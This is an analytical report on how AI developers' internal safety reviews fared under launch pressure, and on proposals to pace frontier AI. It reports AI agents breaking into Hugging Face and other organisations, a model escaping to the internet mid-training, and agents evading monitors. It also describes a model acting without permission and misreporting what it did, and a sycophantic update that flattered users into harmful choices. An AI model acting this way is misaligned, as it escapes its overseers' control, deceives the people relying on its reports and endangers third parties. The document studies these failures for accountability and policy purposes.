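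The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist) and a senior safety leader at Google DeepMind. Their signatures showed support among senior staff but did not bind their employers.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI models' capabilities. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

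He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, who could verify that a company was keeping its promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down, and that any real slowdown still depended on other people. Amodei wanted the US government to grant an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss limits. His position makes sense in the race model, since a team that slows down alone may lose. It also means Anthropic could support a slowdown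 without having to slow down itself unless its rivals agreed.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In the November essay, Amodei wrote that the law should require companies to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when their own staff start using it, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the most capable models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A company's reviewers could then point to a legal requirement that a manager who wanted to go ahead could not waive.

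Two of his other proposals deal with speed. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and that the responsible agency could extend the wait. This would give human researchers time to study the new model before its work affected its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research.

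Amodei would also let the authorities stop the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI, he prefers this to limits on computing power and proposes no specific thresholds, leaving a qualified agency to set them. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

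A mandatory wait would largely remove the competitive penalty if it applied to everyone. But a fixed wait of, say, ninety days might be far longer than a well-understood model needs and too short for one that behaves strangely. Companies might also come to treat the minimum as the normal length of a review, as regulators in the drug studies bunched their decisions around deadlines.

### OpenAI's shared thresholds

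OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. It had raised similar ideas before, suggesting in 2023 that developers might agree on a yearly limit to the growth of AI capability and saying in June 2026 that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

OpenAI's November statement, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, though these could change over time. OpenAI argued that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The second is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold. The second principle resembles Amodei's proposal to hold back models whose safety has not kept up, while the first could hold back even a model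 that had passed every alignment test.

OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. It cited its September pause as an example of caution with "a real competitive cost". For the first threshold, it would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which has become harder as the models have grown more capable. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces this to an essay Pachocki published on 22 November, which called on developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold.

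OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a measure of capability. Perplexity measures how well an AI model predicts text, and a lower number is better. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5.

An agreement needs a common measure, but perplexity has obvious gaps. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch, that Pachocki himself accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more dangerous without moving it closer to a threshold. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders cannot verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code.

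Publishing such figures could increase the danger, if the race model is right about information. Developers already know a good deal about their own models, so the relevant comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that also know their rivals'. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, openness reduces the risk from 56% to 42%. With µ = 5 and e = 1, it raises the risk from about 5% to 19%, because a leader that would have felt safe can now see a rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Publication is therefore easier to justify as part of an enforceable agreement than as a substitute for one.

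OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce its thresholds and what role governments would play. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### Who disagrees

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's September proposal. Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In the race model, one large developer outside an agreement can be enough to make the others abandon it.

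Governments were more hostile. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. If both governments believe that losing would be disastrous, e is close to 1 for them, and they have a strong reason to take risks even if the companies would rather not.

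Others agree that competition is dangerous but do not trust the companies to fix it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower race. A leading company has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down, because that prolongs its lead. This is a reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the rules, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

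Anthropic's delay shows how hard it is to check such promises from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, listing it among the risks to its business. A false disclosure could have legal consequences, so the commentator accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

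Companies could interpret even a binding law leniently. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that legislators could write a requirement that a determined company would find hard to game. He says Anthropic has already written one document to satisfy California's law while keeping another as its real policy. Tech Trenches similarly complains that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is exempt from the 14-day wait. If a team used a new model on the third day to clean up training data, it could describe the work as removing dangerous material or as improving the next model, and both descriptions might be true.

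## What happened to reviews when a release date was at stake?

Most of what the public knows about hurried reviews concerns OpenAI. Journalists, former employees and the company itself have described several of its releases since 2022, and in November 2026 California took it to court. A launch date clearly shortened the review for some of these releases, while for others critics allege that it did but nobody has proved it.

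### GPT-4: up to six months

Testers had up to six months to examine GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, according to a Financial Times investigation that Windows Central summarised. They did not find some dangerous capabilities until two months into testing, so a review of a few weeks would probably have missed those.

OpenAI's testers had plenty of time to review GPT-4, but a business partner put the model in front of users before they had finished. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased model with users in India, as part of a new version of its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, recounted this in a letter to Sam Altman. Microsoft at first denied the test and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

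### GPT-4o: one week

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then about five months old. The Washington Post reported that July that testers had fitted the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week.

Three people told the Post anonymously that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a party for the product before testing began.

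A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave a more favourable account. He expected time to be short, so in April he agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thought a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team had afterwards said, "Let's not do it again."

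The fallback plan was a good idea because a bad test result usually forces an executive to choose between the launch date and the reviewers' advice. With a tested version in reserve, OpenAI could have followed the advice and still launched on time, so nobody had much reason to play down a worrying score. But the plan depended on the tests finding any problem within the week and on someone having time to interpret the results, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that time for analysis would also be limited.

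OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future.

OpenAI and the employees who complained agree that the tests of GPT-4o took a week and that this was uncomfortably short, but they disagree about whether it mattered. The evidence that the process was rushed is strong, because OpenAI's representative confirmed much of it. There is little evidence that the rush did any damage. Even the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody has shown that the tests missed a catastrophic capability.

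Days after GPT-4o launched, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing the company in general. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests, spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He must have been referring to earlier products.

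Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private lawsuit over a ChatGPT user's mental health crisis, later made stronger claims about the same week. It alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. The Post's sources described the week but did not accuse Altman of overruling anyone. The complaint also quotes an employee's remark about planning for the launch, apparently the one the Post published two years earlier. It therefore adds new allegations but no independent support for what the Post had reported.

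### Days for later models

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, and that one who was working on a model at the time called this "reckless".

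The model was o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI, and that they objected to the kind of testing as well as its length. A developer can fine-tune a copy of a model on, say, specialised biology data and test how much that copy would help an attacker. This takes custom data and outside experts, and the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task, but gave no such result for newer models.

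A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints from partway through training instead of the version it released. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It could check this with little effort by rerunning the automated tests on the final models.

OpenAI mainly replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning and that the company documented its methods openly. When a reporter from Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the shorter tests, a spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published four days after the Financial Times story. The new version made quick automated tests the first step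 for every model. OpenAI did not dispute the reported testing times in any of these replies.

In the invented example of review length, the share of faults that reviewers catch depends on the number of days multiplied by the speed at which they find faults. To catch as many in seven days as in six months, they would have to work about 26 times as fast. Software can provide that speedup for tests it can run and score thousands of times overnight. Such a speedup is less plausible for abilities that people discover only by getting to know a model. Finding in one week what GPT-4's testers found after two months would require that slower work to go nine times as fast.

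But OpenAI may not have needed six months for every later model. GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessor, and its testers probably had to invent many tests that later testers could reuse. The reported times also may not be comparable, since six months was the most that GPT-4's testers had, while only some testers of later models had just "days". The figures are good evidence that OpenAI cut testing time sharply, but we can't tell from them how much less its reviewers found.

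### Safety documents that came late

During the same months, OpenAI launched two products before publishing their safety reports, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). It launched Deep Research, a research tool, on 2 February 2025 and GPT-4.1 on 14 April.

The *Tech Brief* gives no explanation from OpenAI for either delay. A few weeks later, the company said its practice was to publish system cards for "big new launches", so a release it considers minor may not need one. This is partly reasonable, because a full report on every small update would take time from testing. But OpenAI itself decides which launches are big, before outsiders have seen the evidence.

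When a report comes out after launch, staff may still have finished the tests beforehand and been slow to write them up. But the delay means that outside experts cannot point out a missing test until the product is already in use. People who write a report after launch also know what the company decided, which makes it tempting to present the evidence as supporting that decision.

Without a public system card, employees can also lose a source of information. One former employee told Obsolete that OpenAI kept details of its safety procedures so separate that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". A public system card would be one of the few ways for someone in that position to check.

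### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one failed review in unusual detail. OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update was routine. Since launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Staff typically develop many small training changes, test each one separately and then combine them. This time they added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, so that training favoured the kinds of answers users had approved of. They also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial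 by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model then went through several kinds of review:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users and with answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experienced model designers talked to the model at length and judged how it felt to use, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".
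- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and staff compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

The automated results for OpenAI's GPT-4o generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and they were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company's release checks included no test for it.

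OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

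The *Tech Brief* gives examples of what users reported in the meantime, including that ChatGPT had endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI does not mention a deadline, and nobody has shown that there was one, so the episode is weak evidence about haste. It is much better evidence about what happens when numbers conflict with reviewers' feelings about a model, the situation Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory describes.

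The numbers were also less informative than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, then judged it partly by the ratings of users in the trial. A model that has learned to win approval will probably get good ratings whether it is useful or flattering, so the trial could miss any flattery the training had encouraged. The expert testers were less likely to miss it because they were using different evidence.

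An invented example shows how informative a tester's vague doubt can be. Suppose 100 of every 2,000 updates have a serious fault in how the model behaves. User trials go well for 95% of the sound updates and 90% of the faulty ones, because users enjoy the faulty models' flattery. Expert testers feel that something is off in 10% of the sound updates and 60% of the faulty ones, regardless of how the trial went.

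| What reviewers know about an update | Sound updates | Faulty updates | Chance that it is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,900 | 100 | 5% |
| The user trial went well | 1,805 | 90 | 4.7% |
| The trial went well, but expert testers have doubts | About 180 | 54 | 23% |

The successful trial barely changes the risk that the update is faulty, since faulty updates do almost as well in trials as sound ones, but the testers' doubts raise it nearly fivefold. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) made a similar criticism at the time. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the people who had tried the model.

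OpenAI's choice is still easier to understand than it may look in hindsight. In the example, more than three-quarters of the updates that worry the testers are sound, so cancelling all of them would waste a lot of good work. OpenAI would have done better to wait a few days while the testers worked out what was bothering them. The delay would have done little harm, since few customers would have missed an update that OpenAI itself expected to be fairly subtle.

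After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, poor reliability and personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. Until then it had used tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

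These changes give more weight, at least on paper, to a reviewer's hunch. Almost three months later, the *Tech Brief* noted that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. It also listed who had approved the update as an open question. OpenAI's account of what went wrong is credible, since companies rarely invent their own mistakes, but it leaves out how many testers had doubts, how firmly they expressed them and whether anyone wanted the update out that week.

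### A launch that may have broken the law

Before 2026, an AI developer in California that departed from its own safety framework broke a promise, but it probably didn't violate any AI-specific law. SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the coding model capable enough to contribute to serious cyberattacks. The company disputed the accusation.

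A campaigning group made this claim, which was more about what OpenAI's rules meant than how much time its reviewers had. But because of the law, a reviewer who says that a launch would break the framework is now also warning managers that it might be illegal.

### Two warnings about monitoring

Some months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the testing continued. The New York Times reported the exchange on 29 September 2026 in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*.

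OpenAI said it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an automated summary that The Straits Times attached to its copy of the story. According to the same summary, independent researchers found security flaws at OpenAI that the company at first dismissed.

The New York Times had seen the messages, so this evidence does not depend on anyone's memory. The employees wrote them before the attack, when they could not have known how the tests would end. This case connects a release date to a safety decision more directly than any other here.

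The report also complicates OpenAI's explanation that it left the model unmonitored because it had underestimated the model's ability. The people who made the decision may have underestimated it, but if the report is right, executives had heard from colleagues who thought the monitoring was inadequate, and had given the schedule as a reason to carry on.

The tests were part of the company's safety work because they were meant to show how capable the models were. A manager who wanted the results before release may have thought it responsible to hurry the tests. The employees were worried about what the models might do during them. This risk grows as models become more capable, and it is easy to leave out of a launch schedule.

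These two warnings are hard to judge because outsiders don't know how many others the same executives received. Someone at a large company is usually worried, and most warnings never reach a newspaper because nothing goes wrong. Overlooking these two would look like an ordinary misjudgement if the executives had received two hundred warnings that year and acted on most of them, but it would be harder to excuse if they had received only five.

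### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges everything in it "on information and belief", which means the state believes it but has not yet proved it.

The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI knew that its models behaved unpredictably and could find unknown weaknesses in computer networks, yet tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI also allegedly left out or removed safeguards deliberately during experiments and training. In the weeks before the attack, the state says, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

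If staff saw the signs and carried on, the state would have evidence that OpenAI put speed first, whereas missing them would show poor monitoring, which might have come from a simple misjudgement. The New York Times report supports the view that staff saw the two warnings and carried on, but the state may have other signs in mind.

Removing safeguards is normal when testers want to know the most a model can do, so OpenAI's decision to remove them is not strong evidence of carelessness by itself. It did make isolation and monitoring more important.

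In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames OpenAI's culture, which he says "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This part of the case bears most directly on internal review, and it will probably be the hardest to prove because a culture is not a single documented decision. Emails like those in The New York Times would help the state, as would records of who asked for more time and what they were told.

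Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI disclosed. The state says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 such incidents public when the suit was filed, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The total counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and some may have been brief and harmless, so it is a poor measure of how serious the problem was. The gap between the two figures is more relevant to the state's claim that OpenAI misled the public.

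The complaint also adds details about 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet. OpenAI says a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes. The state alleges that nothing stopped the run automatically and that it continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. Both accounts could be true if the reviewer opened the alert quickly but nobody acted on it until much later. If the state is right and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts covered this run, the fast detection time hid how long reviewers took to decide to intervene.

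OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics site. It also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

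Pusateri also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he lists what OpenAI has done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. Other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents. This weakens the idea that OpenAI's culture is the whole explanation, but it does not refute the claim that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, because several companies could have made the same mistake under the same competitive pressure.

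The state claims that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, because the danger to other people outweighs the social value of testing in an unsafe way. A court could accept the nuisance claim without deciding why OpenAI tested as it did, so the state could win without a ruling on whether release dates were to blame.

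California wants a court order that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The court order matters more than the penalties because it could require better monitoring regardless of the launch schedule.

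The state's claims remain allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that no court had ruled on them when the state filed. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, but Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported no further step in court. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand the other's documents. If the parties settle before trial, the public may see few of those documents.

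### The reviews that nobody hears about

People learned of these cases because something went wrong or because someone spoke about them. Hurried reviews that worked, or that missed a fault which has not yet caused harm, are unlikely to be reported. The known cases therefore cannot show how often haste leads to a bad release, and they could make haste look more or less dangerous than it is.

To measure the effect of haste, researchers would also need to know how often releases cause trouble after unhurried reviews. Suppose a company hurried 40 reviews and 4 of those releases later caused trouble. That would be strong evidence that haste did harm if only 1 of 40 unhurried releases had caused trouble, but little evidence if 4 had. No AI developer has published these figures for either hurried or unhurried reviews.

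GPT-4's review is the closest example of an unhurried one, but it makes a poor comparison. GPT-4 was a different kind of model from o3, and OpenAI tested it when the company had far fewer users and less experience. The review also had a serious lapse in India that was unrelated to how much time the testers had. The drug and patent studies could compare thousands of decisions because public agencies recorded the date of each one. An AI developer could keep similar records of how much time reviewers requested and received for each release, and which faults emerged later.

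The evidence is also heavily weighted towards OpenAI, which is well known, has many former employees who have spoken publicly, and has published long accounts of its own failures. A developer that publishes less and whose staff don't speak publicly would have a cleaner public record even if its reviews were worse.

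## When has internal review delayed or stopped a model?

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. No regulator had demanded the cancellation, and nobody has reported that the model harmed anyone. The decision is evidence that developers don't always put the release date first. Developers have disclosed at least eight other delays or stops since July 2025, half of them after something had already gone wrong.

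### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, where it would handle complex tasks with less human help. The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

The model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, and it did not always tell users accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when doing so was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Outsiders therefore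 don't know how large the decline was.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). If the result was close, the decision is more impressive, because a narrow failure is easy to explain away when a launch is a few weeks off. But Jain may have been describing a bad result politely.

The model was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, and customers would have noticed the improvement. If an agent needs a password it does not have, a lazy one gives up, a careful one asks the user, and an overeager one looks for somebody else's password. Training that rewards finished tasks can make a lazy agent overeager. Jain described the balance between persistence and staying within limits as a trade-off, so the launch would have given users a product that was both more useful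 and riskier.

None of the reports names the person who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he had chosen, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The reviewers' findings stopped the launch, but the case doesn't show that reviewers could have stopped it if Altman had wanted to go ahead. Earlier that month, he had joined calls for slower AI development, and he would have found it awkward to release a model that his staff considered more deceptive than the last one.

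The decision also fits the promise OpenAI made, after a GPT-4o update that flattered users, to let deception and poor reliability block a launch. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of OpenAI blocking a launch for these reasons.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the GPT-6.1 Astra launch was easier because customers still had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which had gone on sale less than a month before. OpenAI also kept the work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the company planned to find the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6.

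### OpenAI's restrictions in August

OpenAI had already stopped several kinds of work that summer, for two separate reasons.

The first incident was the attack on Hugging Face. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, and staff then decided case by case which work could resume. The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated one model that took part in the attack, which it had never released or publicly named.

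The second reason was an internal test result. Astra had played no part in the attack, but on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

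The Astra restrictions are good evidence that a written threshold can affect a company's behaviour. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI restricted Astra before it was sure the model was Critical. But reviewers reported their result less than three weeks after the company had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. OpenAI cited both developments when it explained why it was slowing down, so we can't tell how strictly it would have treated the same result in June.

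OpenAI gave no figure for the "great cost" of its new security requirements. The requirements also interrupted safety research, which often needs the same models and tools, so OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

Astra went on sale in early September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. To support the release, OpenAI cited a test built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. With the usual safeguards off, its older GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. But Mint reports that in simulations run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people depend on. The two tests covered different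 situations, so their results may both be right, but OpenAI's result doesn't show that Astra would stay within its limits generally.

Days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic argued that it did not need one for its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as saying that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. A pause can therefore help a company commercially, since researchers who resign may join a competitor. Freedman also expected market pressure to influence how long such efforts lasted.

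### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The monitor detected this within minutes. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI's statement broadly supports California's account of the delay.

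If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts covered this run, its teams had the authority to stop it much sooner. Instead, they seem to have taken the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that they might not need to stop the run.

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By that count, the pause began around 20 September, about five days before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The company was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack, but it was not reacting to a public outcry over this escape.

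During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its training environments, where it had left a few services connected to the outside for logging, measurement and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost every one of these services. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the faults it had found and resumed training without internet access.

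The August pause was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, which had also used it to secure its research environments. But the findings show that the pause ended before the company had found many of the weaknesses it was meant to fix. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the escape happened 23 days later.

OpenAI has since built Control Room, a system that can cut a research job off from its model. The software that runs the model checks whether each job still has permission to continue. Once someone orders a stop, the job stops receiving output from the model within 35 seconds, even if the job's own software ignores the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that research jobs using agents now need an approved safety case. Control Room carries out a stop much faster, but most of the delay in September seems to have come before anyone gave the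 order.

Outsiders had no chance to judge whether training was safe to resume, because OpenAI described the restart and the repairs only on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found separate flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw*.

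### Anthropic, Meta and earlier cases

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests in which they had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's argument that it needed no pause was about its most capable models as a whole, so this partial stop did not strictly contradict it, but it did show that the company thought some of its testing was unsafe to continue.

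Anthropic later postponed training its next model, but this case differs because Amodei did not attribute the delay to a failed test or an incident.

Meta's case is the hardest to assess. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had said Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. The delay supported his argument that companies can hold back their own models when necessary, so he had a reason to emphasise safety. Companies also delay products that are unfinished or too expensive to run. Without the test results or the original launch date, outsiders cannot tell how much safety contributed to the delay.

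Reuters reported in 2021 that internal reviews had led Google's cloud business to turn down a financial firm's idea of using AI to decide whom to lend to, and Microsoft to restrict software that mimics voices. These decisions cost the companies only a client or some sales of a specialised product. They also came before the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made general-purpose models so commercially important.

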